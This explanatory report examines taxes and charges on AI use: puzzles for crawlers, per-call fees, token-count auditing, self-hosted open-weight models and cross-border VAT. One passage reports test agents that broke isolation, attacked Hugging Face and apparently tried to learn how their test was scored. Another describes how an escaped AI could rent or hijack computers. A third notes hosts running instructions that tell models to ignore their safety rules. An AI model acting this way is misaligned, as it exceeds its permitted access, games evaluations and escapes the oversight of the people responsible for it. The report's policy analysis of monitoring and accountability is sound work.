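At a common setting, the puzzle requires 16 zero bits, or about 65,000 tries. A computer that makes a million tries per second needs less than a tenth of a second. A crawler that solved one puzzle on each of a million websites would need about 18 hours on one such computer. At a rental price of 5 cents an hour, the whole job would cost about 91 cents, which is no obstacle to a company that spends billions on chips. A website could require more zeros, but 10 more would make an ordinary visitor wait over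 a minute.

Anubis nevertheless kept many crawlers out at first, probably more because they couldn't attempt its puzzle than because solving it took too much computing. Simple crawlers download a page without running the programs in it, which the puzzle requires. This kind of protection lasts only until the crawler's developers add the missing ability. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles. The puzzles can also lock out people who turn off web page programs in their browsers for privacy.

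Other websites charge crawlers money. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare announced a trial of "pay per crawl", in which a website sets a price per page and refuses crawlers that don't pay. The system uses the same "Payment Required" code as x402. Unlike a puzzle, the charge gives the website some income, and it can be set high enough to affect what crawlers do. If the price were one cent per page, it would cost a company $10 million to collect a billion pages for training, but it would cost an assistant only 3 cents to read three pages to answer a user's question.

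Cloudflare can enforce the price only because it stands between the website and its visitors and can block crawlers that don't pay. To block a crawler, it first has to recognise it. A crawler disguised as an ordinary browser may get the page for free, so the charge falls first on companies that identify their crawlers honestly.

### When a cent is enough to stop an agent

On the Toronto exchange, the fast traders began sending fewer messages in the last days of March, before the fee started. Malinova and colleagues suggest that the traders were adjusting their algorithms in advance. If so, people rewrote the software because they expected the fee to cost them money.

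A charge on AI agents would probably work the same way at first, and its effect would depend on the operator's size. Suppose a government charges one cent per call, and an engineer could halve the calls in the chair job for $10,000. A company that places one such order a month pays $2 in charges and would never recover the cost. A company that places 3,000 a month pays $6,000, so it would save $3,000 a month and recover the cost in less than four months. An operator could also put the price in the agent's instructions and ask it to spend less, which would cost almost nothing to try.

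Stopping an activity altogether is harder, because the charge must be larger than what the operator gains from the action. The gains in the table are invented, except the gain for the chair job, which uses the earlier assumption that the agent saves the company $300.

| Use of one model call | Gain to the operator, after ordinary costs | Worth doing with a one-cent charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Write one spam message | 0.1 cents | No |
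| Sort one customer comment for a charity | 0.5 cents | No |
| Take one step in the chair job | about $1.45 | Yes |
| Write a forged $40,000 invoice that works one time in 1,000 | $40 | Yes |

The charge stops the spam and the charity's sorting but not the fraud. To deter the forger, it would have to exceed $40 a call, which would end almost every legitimate use of AI. The same problem arises with Laurie and Clayton's example of fake medicines, because the most profitable abuse is the last to stop. A charge therefore works best against harm that comes from volume, such as spam or crawlers that overload a website, where each action is worth very little to the person behind it.

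Small charges also deter abuse better when abusers use more of the service than everyone else. Spammers sent hundreds of times as many emails as ordinary people, but even that gap was too small once they could hijack computers. With AI agents, abusers may use less than legitimate users. The chair job takes 200 calls, and a software company's agents may make many thousands in a day, while a fraudster might need only five to write a convincing letter. At one cent per call, the chair company would pay $2 and the fraudster 5 cents.

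The fraudster might not pay even that. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers could solve the puzzles on hijacked computers, and a fraudster could similarly use a stolen API key and leave its owner with the bill. Raising the charge would then cost the victim more without deterring the thief.

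## Can AI use be counted honestly?

A charge of one cent per call requires someone to count the calls. The chair company can do this itself, because its own agent sent all 200. It can't check the other figures as easily, because the provider splits the text into tokens, runs the chips and writes the invoice.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
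| Model call | How often a program asked a model for something | The operator and the provider, from their own logs | Put more work into each call |
| Token | How much text the model read and wrote | The provider, and the operator for text it can see | Split the text differently, or misstate the hidden reasoning |
| FLOP | How much arithmetic the chips did | Whoever runs the chips | Leave out part of the work, such as failed attempts |
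| Electricity | How much energy a site used | The power company, from its meter | Move the work to a site that the charge doesn't cover |
| Money | What the customer paid | Buyer, seller, banks and auditors | Bundle AI with other products, or sell it cheaply to a related company |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that records of money and compute can each supply information the other lacks. A company that buys answers from an outside provider may not know how much compute the answers took, but it knows what it paid. Electricity use is a less precise measure of compute, because different chips use different amounts of power for the same calculation.

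### Why tokens are not a standard unit

Every model cuts text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) explains that developers start the list with individual letters. A program then finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. With GPT-6.1's list of about 200,000 tokens, "meeting" is one token, but the Swedish "mötet" is two.

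The lists also differ between companies. In early 2026, the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" took about nine tokens on Claude and five on Gemini or Grok.

Silfverström, a co-founder of the software company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences through twelve models from nine developers. Depending on the model, the Swedish version used 32 to 68 percent more tokens than the English one, and the Finnish version used up to twice as many. If all the text in the chair job were in Swedish, its 2 million tokens would rise to 2.64 to 3.36 million, and its $10 bill to $13.20 to $16.80.

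Some languages use many more tokens than others. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, repeats results that the magazine Rest of World reported two days earlier. They come from a September study by a research consortium on language fairness in AI, which calls the extra cost a hidden "tokenizer tax". Among the 20 languages most used online, the language that used the most tokens took 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Across 200 languages, that ratio reached 17 in one model.

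The number of speakers doesn't fully explain the gap. Asturian, a minority language in Spain, is missing from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but it still needs fairly few tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles better-documented languages such as Italian. The design of the list matters too. Arnett et al. (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, narrowed the gap by choosing a suitable list size for each language and by letting tokens run across the spaces between words. A government that set a separate tax rate for each language would therefore have to revise its rates whenever a developer changed its list.

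The extra tokens take more computing, so a provider that charges for them isn't cheating. But a Swedish company with a higher token count than an English one hasn't necessarily used AI for more work.

### Splitting the same text into more pieces

A provider can also cheat by misreporting tokens, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see the same word.

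Requiring providers to publish each token's probability would make this harder. Many providers stop their models from choosing very unlikely tokens, so a split that contains such tokens could expose a false report. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. In their simulations, a simple program overcharged by up to 11.2 percent on a small Llama model with loose limits on unlikely tokens. With tighter limits, the figure fell to 1.8 or 0.28 percent. The simulations show that a provider could overcharge this way, but they don't show whether any provider does.

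They propose charging by the character. They prove that if the total price is the sum of the prices of the tokens, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. Customers could then check the bill for visible text by counting characters. The provider's profit would vary, because some text needs more tokens per character. Charging by the character would also create a new price difference between languages, since Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing.

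Another approach is to keep charging by the token and test the provider's reports. In Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, an auditor sends the provider a series of questions. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number reported. The auditor then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

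new score = old score × (1 + λ × excess tokens)

Here λ sets how much each answer changes the score. An honest provider's excess averages zero, so its score doesn't grow on average. The auditor accuses the provider if the score passes 20, a limit that keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5 percent. If λ is 0.02 and a provider adds three tokens to every answer, the score grows by 6 percent each time and passes 20 after 52 answers. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

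The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token to make the estimates. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer would have to provide them.

### Reasoning that nobody outside can see

Counting characters doesn't help when the provider hides the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the receipt for a question about the speed of a ship. OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens, but the customer saw only 326 of them because the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning. Competitors could use this reasoning to train their own models, so providers have a motive to hide it.

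Wang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. In one test, 63.81 percent of the estimates were within 33 percent of the true length. For the ship question, that range is about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens, so a provider could add a few hundred tokens without being noticed. The method also adds up estimates over many bills, which improves accuracy if the errors cancel out.

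*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires more of the provider, which must turn its hidden reasoning into numerical fingerprints and commit to them with hashes so that it can't change them later. An auditor then checks a sample of the fingerprints and tests whether the reasoning seems related to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts, but 40.1 percent when only 10 percent of the tokens were fake.

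These detection rates look much less reassuring when the provider knows how the audit works. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played the part of such a provider in *Token Inflation*. Against Sun and colleagues' method, they inflated the hidden count by an average of 1,469 percent without detection, which would raise an honest $100 bill to $1,569. Against Wang and colleagues' method, they managed 247 percent when the auditor had trained its model on data from the provider. They also evaded the running-score test, in which the auditor can read all the reasoning and judges many answers together. They could overstate the total by 50.85 percent while keeping the score low.

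A bill 15 times too high would probably make a customer suspicious whatever the audit found. A moderate overcharge is more worrying, because hidden reasoning varies so much in length that customers have little idea what is normal.

Hoque and colleagues attribute all three failures to the provider's control of the evidence. They recommend using evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as a receipt signed by a secure part of the chip that counts the tokens. This would settle disputes about how the model split visible text into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to prove that the model produced the tokens while working on that request, because a provider could otherwise feed padding through the counter and get a valid receipt for it. Hoque and colleagues haven't built such a system, and they don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

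Even then, a provider could train its model to reason for longer than necessary. The model would have produced every token on the bill, but the customer would pay more for the same answer.

### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider can also count tokens correctly but bill for a more expensive model than the one it used. Suppose it answers 20 of the chair job's 200 calls with a model that normally costs 25 cents per million tokens, but charges the usual $5. At 10,000 tokens per call, the company overpays by 95 cents. Its usage records will also name a model that didn't answer those 20 calls, which could mislead anyone who later investigates a mistake.

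*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Models can usually give only the name of their model family, and a hidden instruction from the provider can make them give a different one. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognise a model by its writing. Earlier researchers had told different models apart this way about 98 percent of the time. But when the substitute was a compressed copy of the original, which is cheaper to run, the programs did no better than chance.

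Statistical tests can do better, but a crude one will mistake honest differences for fraud, because two companies may run the same model with different settings for randomness or repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how unlikely each of the provider's answers is. A change of settings shifts most of these measurements together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and then counts the answers that still look unusual.

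The developers tried the test on 26 apparently honest services and on mixtures in which they had swapped some of the answers themselves. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When 10 percent of answers were swapped, a test using 200 requests caught the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in model calls and also took a few minutes on one chip.

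The test did poorly, however, in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform. It caught only 7 percent of cases even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. When another company hosted the same substitute, the test caught 69 percent of cases when only 10 percent of the answers were swapped. Results can therefore depend on how a company runs a model as well as on which model it is.

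An older test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did worse in the same comparison. It compares a provider's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. *API-TAIL* adapted the test to allow for honest differences in settings, and this version caught none of the 10 percent swaps. The 2025 paper also warns that a provider could recognise an auditor's unusual questions and send them to the real model.

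Both tests need the model's parameters, so they work only for open-weight models. A customer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT has no genuine copy to compare with.

### Three ways to check the count for a tax

Most of these studies test for overcharging, but a tax office mainly has to worry about providers that report too little. The running-score test would miss under-reporting, because under-reporting lowers the score. An auditor could reverse the test, but a provider could also leave whole requests out of its tax return. No test of individual answers would find those requests, so the tax office would need customers' invoices or an independent log.

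Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks, which the cloud company would carry out in order until one works. The company would first check the token count from outside the model, using its own logs. Irwin and colleagues list ideas researchers could develop for this, including watermarks (statistical patterns in the text that could confirm the model and the count), secure hardware, and guesses at the length of hidden reasoning. For the guesses, they suggest building on Wang and colleagues' method, which Hoque and colleagues have since evaded.

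If the outside check fails, the government would use a standard token count for each type of model, an idea that Irwin and colleagues take from Norway's taxes on oil. An independent commission would work out how many tokens each model uses in an average call and keep the figure up to date. Suppose the average is 10,000 tokens and the provider reports only 4,000 for each of the chair job's 200 calls. At a 10 percent rate, the provider would owe $1 instead of 40 cents.

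A standard rate limits cheating, but it is imprecise because one call may produce a single word and another thousands of reasoning tokens. An honest provider whose customers ask short questions could pay too much, while a provider whose customers run long tasks could report the average and hide the rest. The tax office would also need to know which model ran, which first requires a solution to model substitution.

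As a last resort, companies would have to show outside auditors how their models produced the text. Irwin and colleagues expect resistance, because this could expose trade secrets. The EU's AI Act offers some precedent, since it lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system if the company's documents and other tests are not enough.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that outside checks and standard rates are "unsolved problems", so for now a token tax would require inspections inside companies. This is a serious weakness, since enforceability is one of the proposal's main claimed advantages. H.R. 10044 largely avoids the problem because most companies would pay based on their revenue, which accountants already know how to audit.

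### Tokens or FLOPs

Irwin and colleagues concede that a tax on FLOPs may be easier to audit. They still prefer a tax on tokens, partly because a FLOP tax would be lower for a more efficient model that replaced the same amount of human work.

The same argument applies to tokens. If a better model writes the same website in 500 tokens instead of 1,000, the tax owed at a fixed rate per token falls by half, even though the website replaces just as much work. Neither unit measures the value of the result, since a program that doesn't run can use as many tokens and FLOPs as one that does.

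FLOPs do have an advantage as a measure of resources. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. A million freshly processed tokens would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs on a model that uses 10 billion parameters, and 100 times as many on one that uses a trillion. The token count is the same for both. Splitting "Damascus" into four tokens on the invoice also doesn't change the number of FLOPs.

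But customers can't read a FLOP count off the chips. The company running the chips usually has to estimate the total, for example from the hours of use and how busy the chips were. The estimate is also hard to divide among customers, because providers process many requests together on the same chip. Irwin and colleagues add that tokens allow different rates for different models, and they are open to combining the two taxes.

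### What belongs in the count

Someone also has to decide which work to include. Casper and colleagues offer seven principles for this. They wrote them for model development, because some laws apply only above a certain cost or amount of training compute, but several also suit everyday use.

They would count everything a developer spends to produce the finished system, including on work that seems remote from it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model had a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, a more powerful model whose output helped train V3. For the chair job, the same principle would mean counting failed attempts and any calls that subagents made.

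Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. Developers needn't count the cost of free resources that anyone can use, though regulators might still count those the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its cost out of the count. Developers also needn't count the cost of work done only to reduce risks to society.

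The safety exemption could matter a lot for agents. If the chair company uses a second model to check each payment, and those checks make up 40 of the 200 calls, a charge of one cent per call adds 40 cents to the cost of checking. An exemption would remove that charge, but it would also tempt operators to label ordinary calls as safety checks. Casper and colleagues expect developers to try something similar, so they would require a justification that an auditor can examine.

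Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as long as the developer explains them in an itemised report. They recommend separate limits for money and compute, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, replacing human-written text with machine-generated text saves money but takes a lot of computing. They also want regulators to update the limits and accounting rules regularly. They acknowledge that detailed reports are a burden and could expose sensitive information.

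Comparing units could also help catch false reports of use. If a data centre's electricity use suggests five times as much work as the tokens its customers reported, an inspector has reason to ask questions. But the difference might come from training or idle machines, and it wouldn't show which customer was responsible for any false report.

### Small calls with large effects

An exact count would still be a poor guide to what an agent did. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 500-token poem costs 2 cents. A 20-token command to delete a company's customer files costs less than a tenth of a cent. A charge based on tokens, FLOPs or price would be about 25 times higher for the poem, and a charge per call would be the same for both.

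Higher rates for risky actions wouldn't fix this even if providers labelled every call honestly, because providers often can't tell which actions are risky. The same command may delete old test files or the only copy of the accounts, depending on the computer where it runs. The company's file server can record how much it deleted, and a bank can record that it transferred $40,000. These records don't rely on the provider's token count, though they don't show whether the action was a mistake.

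## Can a charge reach open-weight models, foreign providers and in-house agents?

A charge on AI use usually needs a seller who reports the sale, so it is easier to escape than a bank's records. A bank records a $40,000 transfer whichever model ordered it and wherever that model was running. In 2023, Mowshowitz raised four problems with enforcing Slesinsky's tax: people can run models themselves, an AI may have escaped human control, tax collectors are slow, and some countries won't take part. He thought solving all four robustly would take "a rather draconian monitoring regime" covering the whole world.

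Three years later, the first problem looks worse because the models people can run themselves have become so good. The last looks more manageable than he suggested, at least for large companies that sell to the public.

### Three months behind

Self-hosting threatens a tax only if downloadable models are good enough to replace the taxed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a closed model on public sale first matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

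On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese-built Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

Other measures put open-weight models several months behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for hacking and related skills, which matter more than most if the worry is harm. A tax on closed models alone would therefore be a charge for getting an ability a few months early.

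The strongest open-weight models, however, need expensive hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even if an operator compresses each parameter to 4 bits, the model takes up 550 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. The operator would need seven chips to hold the model, and in practice would buy a server with eight. At $30,000 each, the eight chips would cost $240,000.

A company that places 3,000 orders a month like the chair job pays its provider $30,000 a month. If the server could do all that work, it would pay for itself in eight months, ignoring electricity and staff. A 10 percent token tax on the provider's bill would shorten this to a little over seven months. So a modest tax only slightly increases a heavy user's existing incentive to leave the provider, and a company that places one order a month has no reason to leave.

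Smaller machines run weaker models. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model on another Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a decent laptop. It can write a scam email, though it would be a poor choice for a week of engineering work.

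### How much AI use has no seller

Nobody seems to have measured the share of AI use that is self-hosted. The available figures are counts of machines, developers or companies, which cannot be converted into a share of tokens.

The best count of machines comes from *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS security study done with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the model files used 4-bit compression, as one would expect on ordinary hardware.

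The scan counted only machines left open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, unless the owner changes a setting. The scan couldn't detect machines whose owners left that setting alone, and there may be far more of them. It also counted machines that hardly ever run. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while 13 percent of them produced about three-quarters of all the sightings.

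Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 people who help decide how their organisations run AI. Nineteen percent said their organisations used a mixture of cloud, their own premises and "edge" computers close to users. This figure doesn't measure how many organisations run their own models, because a company with such a mixture may still buy most of its model calls, and one that uses only the cloud may run its own model on rented chips. Akamai sells edge computing, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

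Using an open-weight model differs from self-hosting one, and surveys can blur the two. In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Many of the open-model users probably pay a company to run the model for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI was handling through its paid developer service at the end of March. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting, since hosts like Fireworks spare them the work of running the chips.

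A tax can reach Fireworks as easily as it can reach OpenAI, but Cuban would exempt open-source models. If the exemption covers models that companies host for a fee, he would give up a lot of money. At his maximum rate of 50 cents per million tokens, a tax on 40 trillion tokens a day would raise $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, although a rate that high would surely reduce the number of tokens. He hoped to raise $10 billion in total.

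If hosted models remain this popular, the self-hosting exemption would lose much less revenue, so open-weight models may be a smaller revenue problem than they seem. They remain a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what each agent did, because the machines in the SentinelLABS scan generate no invoices.

### The company that cuts its wage bill

H.R. 10044 has an unusual rule for open-weight models. Casar's office says that the company deploying the model pays the tax "if that model is used by the company to reduce workforce costs". The tax therefore applies to the employers Casar is worried about and not to a student running a model on a laptop.

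The tax would be very hard to apply. Suppose the chair company buys a server, runs Ergo on it and lets its agent do the purchasing. When one of its two purchasing clerks leaves, the company doesn't hire a replacement. To collect the tax, an inspector has to establish at least that the company is running a model, that the model lowered the company's wage bill, and how many tokens it used.

The first may be fairly easy in a sizeable company. A $240,000 server appears in the accounts, and employees know whether they work with an AI system. An unhappy former employee might report it.

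The second requires knowing what the company would have spent on wages without the model. Payroll records can show that the wage bill fell, but the cause may have been lower sales, or the clerk may have had little to do for years. If the wage bill rose because the company was growing, the model may still have saved it from hiring three more people. The company could also say that its agent only helps the remaining clerk compare more suppliers, and this could well be true. Most uses of AI at work save somebody time, so the rule would cover nearly all of them if read broadly, and only those of companies that had recorded a plan to replace staff if read narrowly.

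An official could make the test more mechanical. The law might presume a reduction if a company's wage bill falls by more than a tenth in the year after it installs a model, and leave the company to prove another cause. The presumption would also apply to some companies that cut wages because of a slump, and it would miss companies that grow without hiring.

The inspector could calculate the amount using the price that a host such as Fireworks charges for the same model. The token count would have to come from the company's own logs, and a company that expects to be taxed based on its logs has a reason not to keep any.

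The rule is also unclear about hosts. Under a literal reading of the press release, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax only if it is cutting its own wage bill. Fireworks uses such models to earn revenue and may have no clerks to replace, so even if it counts as the deployer, the tax might not apply to its 40 trillion tokens a day. PRIA's summary describes the taxpayers as those who develop, sell access to or modify large models, which would include Fireworks but might leave out a company that runs an unmodified model for itself. The choice between these descriptions could affect how much the tax raises more than the rate does.

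The rule holds the wrong users accountable. A fraudster who runs a model at home has no employees whose wages the model could reduce, so the fraudster owes nothing and need not file a return. The chair company, which has an address, a payroll and a tax number, would have to account for its use of AI.

### Registering the chips

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosting a core problem for their plan, because the cloud companies that are supposed to do the checking can't check a company that self-hosts. They don't claim to have a solution, but suggest that researchers start with the chips.

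One idea, from earlier work on controlling AI through its hardware, is an international registry of advanced chips. Each chip's entry would name its owner, who would presumably have to update the entry after a sale. An inspector who saw that the chair company owned eight H100s could then ask what it did with them.

A registry wouldn't show how a company uses its chips, because the same chips can forecast the weather or draw cartoons. So Irwin and colleagues would add checks in the hardware. A protected part of the chip could sign a statement about how the chip was being used, as the kernel in InterSAGE signs an agent's usage records. If this worked, the inspector could learn that the chips had spent 600 hours in March running a language model, without relying on the company's word. They leave several questions to researchers, including whether such a check can tell inference from other work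 and whether a worldwide registry is feasible.

Server rental records could cover some of the AI use that a charge on tokens misses, without any new equipment. A company that rents a server by the hour to run its own copy of Ergo buys no tokens, but its cloud provider knows who rented the server and for how long. The provider could report the rental even if it never saw a prompt.

Both methods would miss ordinary computers. A registry can track chips that cost $30,000 and go to a limited number of buyers, but it can't track every gaming card and laptop, which seem to make up most of the machines in the SentinelLABS scan. Mowshowitz asked in 2023 how anyone would check whether every computer in the world was running a language model, and compared it to taxing humans for thinking. The proposals since then don't explain how to check for small models.

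How much this matters depends on what small models can do. About 48 percent of the hosts SentinelLABS found let the model use tools, so many could already act as agents. A tiny share, 201 hosts, ran standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls that count a lower bound because it could see only the instructions exposed to the outside.

Finding a machine doesn't always lead to its owner, either. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the network type for about a fifth of the hosts. Others were on home internet connections, where a security team can see the activity but has no contract with the owner and no authority to switch anything off.

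### Agents that never leave the building

Mowshowitz was also thinking of companies' use of their own models, which he thought relatively dangerous. An AI company's internal agents may be stronger than anything it sells, and it can run huge numbers of them without selling anything.

In one such case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

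OpenAI was running its own models for its own purposes, so nobody bought a model call, and neither a sales tax nor a VAT would have recorded anything. H.R. 10044 might have counted the tokens if it applies to all tokens "processed", as PRIA puts it, and not only to those sold. If, for illustration, each of the 1,200 agents had used as many tokens as the chair job, together they would have used 2.4 billion tokens, worth $12,000 at $5 per million, and the 2 percent tax would have been $240. The bill charges the larger of two sums, and OpenAI's revenue may well produce the larger one, so the $240 might not have changed the tax.

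Internal usage records might have helped. If every agent had its own identifier, the records would have shown which agents were active, when, and as part of which test. A supervisor might have noticed that some were using far more tokens than their task required. But high token use alone isn't proof of a break-in, because an agent working honestly on a hard problem also uses a lot of tokens. The messages between the agents would have been better evidence, and a system like InterSAGE, which logs each message as an action, would have kept them.

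METR counted the agents and described their apparent motives, so OpenAI must have had fairly detailed records. It seems to have lacked a person or program that read them in time and could stop the agents. To reduce the risk of another such case, a government would do better to require AI companies to log and monitor their internal agents than to tax them.

It would also have little trouble finding the companies, because only a few firms can run 1,200 frontier agents at once, and all of them are known. An inspector with the right to see their logs could therefore reach in-house use that a tax on sales would miss, though not use on a laptop in someone's home.

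### An AI with no operator

The OpenAI agents were disobedient, but their operator was still paying for the computers and could presumably turn them off. Mowshowitz's worst case is an AI that has escaped human control and isn't in any one place where officials could enforce a tax. He questioned whether a tax collector would appear and stop it computing until it paid.

An escaped AI would still need chips to run on. It might rent them, perhaps with stolen money, and would then pay any tax as part of the price, like any other customer. The tax would slow it down only if it ran out of funds, and Mowshowitz points out that providers already cut off customers who don't pay. A prepaid wallet does the same more strictly. Both protections rely on the ordinary price, and a tax of a few percent adds hardly anything to it.

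It might instead use other people's computers. The SentinelLABS scan found a core of about 23,000 machines that are online most of the time, and many of them accept requests from anyone. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send them work for free while the owners pay for the electricity. A frontier model couldn't copy itself onto a home computer with room for 8 billion parameters, but it could give small jobs to the models already there. Any charge for that work would fall on the owners, who wouldn't know about it.

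A deposit would do no better, since an AI with no operator has nobody to put up the money or to mind losing it. Of the schemes in this debate, only those that make other parties refuse unidentified agents would hinder such an AI, and it might evade them by using a stolen identity.

### The tax return arrives too late

Mowshowitz objects that AI threats may develop in hours or days, whereas a tax authority takes months to notice that someone hasn't paid. He is right about any tax that depends on a return. H.R. 10044 would collect once a year and, according to PRIA, would cover only transactions that begin at least a year after the bill became law. If an agent ran out of control in January, the company might not account for its tokens until more than twelve months later.

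He was less right about charges in general, because some are collected before the action. A payment system like x402 gives the agent no answer until it has paid, and a deposit has to be in place before the agent starts work. A government could also have providers collect a tax with each call, as shops do with sales tax, so an operator with an empty account would have to stop at once. That would remove the delay for anyone who buys model calls, but not for those who run their own models.

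Speed matters much less if the purpose is revenue, since money that arrives a few months later is just as good. It also matters less for accountability, because investigators work after the event, but the evidence must survive until then. A company that deletes its logs after six months, the usual minimum under the EU's AI Act, will have no logs to show an auditor who asks in spring about the previous summer. SentinelLABS saw more than a third of the hosts it found only once, so they may have gone before it looked again.

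### Selling from abroad

Mowshowitz asked what would happen if China refused to join an international agreement on the tax, or if the Cayman Islands declined to collect it and sold AI services to everyone else. He thought a tax haven would have an extreme advantage if tax made up most of the cost of using AI.

VAT is a partial precedent for charging foreign AI providers. Since 2003, the European Union has required companies outside it to charge VAT when they sell digital services to consumers inside it, and many other countries have copied the approach. The tax depends on where the customer is, so moving the company or its data centre to the Cayman Islands doesn't change the amount due.

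Suppose again that someone in Greece buys $100 of tokens for personal use from an American company. The company works out the customer's country from evidence such as the billing address and IP address, adds Greek VAT at 24 percent, and collects $124. Every three months it files one return with a single EU country, which passes the $24 on to Greece. When the buyer is a business, the seller usually adds no tax. The buyer declares the VAT itself and, in most cases, reclaims it on the same return.

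This works well for large companies that want to keep selling to Europeans. They have a brand to protect, they use banks and card networks that cooperate with governments, and there are few enough of them for officials to monitor. It doesn't need agreement from the country where the company is based, and it is the best evidence for the claim by Irwin and colleagues that a token tax could be based on where the customer is.

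The system has several gaps. A small foreign seller with no staff or property in Greece may never register, and the Greek tax office can do little about it unless the seller's own government helps. A customer can pretend to live in another country, or pay from an anonymous wallet that shows no country. Because the tax is 24 percent of the price, the system collects nothing when a Chinese company gives away a model's parameters and a Greek engineer downloads them.

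The Cayman company in the example could also sell finished work instead of tokens. If it used an AI agent to compare suppliers and sold the chair company a two-page report, no tokens would cross the border, and a tax on tokens alone would not apply to the sale. A general VAT would, because it covers reports as well as tokens. This is another reason to prefer a broad tax to a special one, at least for raising money.

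Taxes based on where the computing happens are more exposed to foreign competition, because a company can move a data centre more easily than it can move its customers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, quoted by Leddy, warn that ending tax breaks for American data centres could push that investment overseas.

The European system provides little information about AI. The seller's return gives a total for each country and doesn't name customers. Sellers must keep records of individual sales for ten years, which could help an investigator who already knew which company to ask. But like other payment records, they wouldn't show what the customer did with the tokens.

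### When a powerful country objects

A country may be able to collect a tax from foreign companies but decide that the consequences would be too harmful. Irwin and colleagues worry that the United States and China, which control most of the AI industry, could in effect veto a token tax in a smaller country. They cite as a precedent the dispute over digital services taxes, which several European countries placed on the revenue of large internet companies, most of them American.

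France introduced a 3 percent tax of this kind in 2019. The US government decided that the tax discriminated against American companies and threatened tariffs on French goods, including cheese and sparkling wine. It suspended the tariffs before they took effect, and France kept the tax.

Canada's own 3 percent tax was due to collect its first payments on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs on any country with such a tax and to limit exports of American technology and chips to it. The export limits would be especially serious for a country that wanted to tax AI, since it would need those chips to run any AI of its own.

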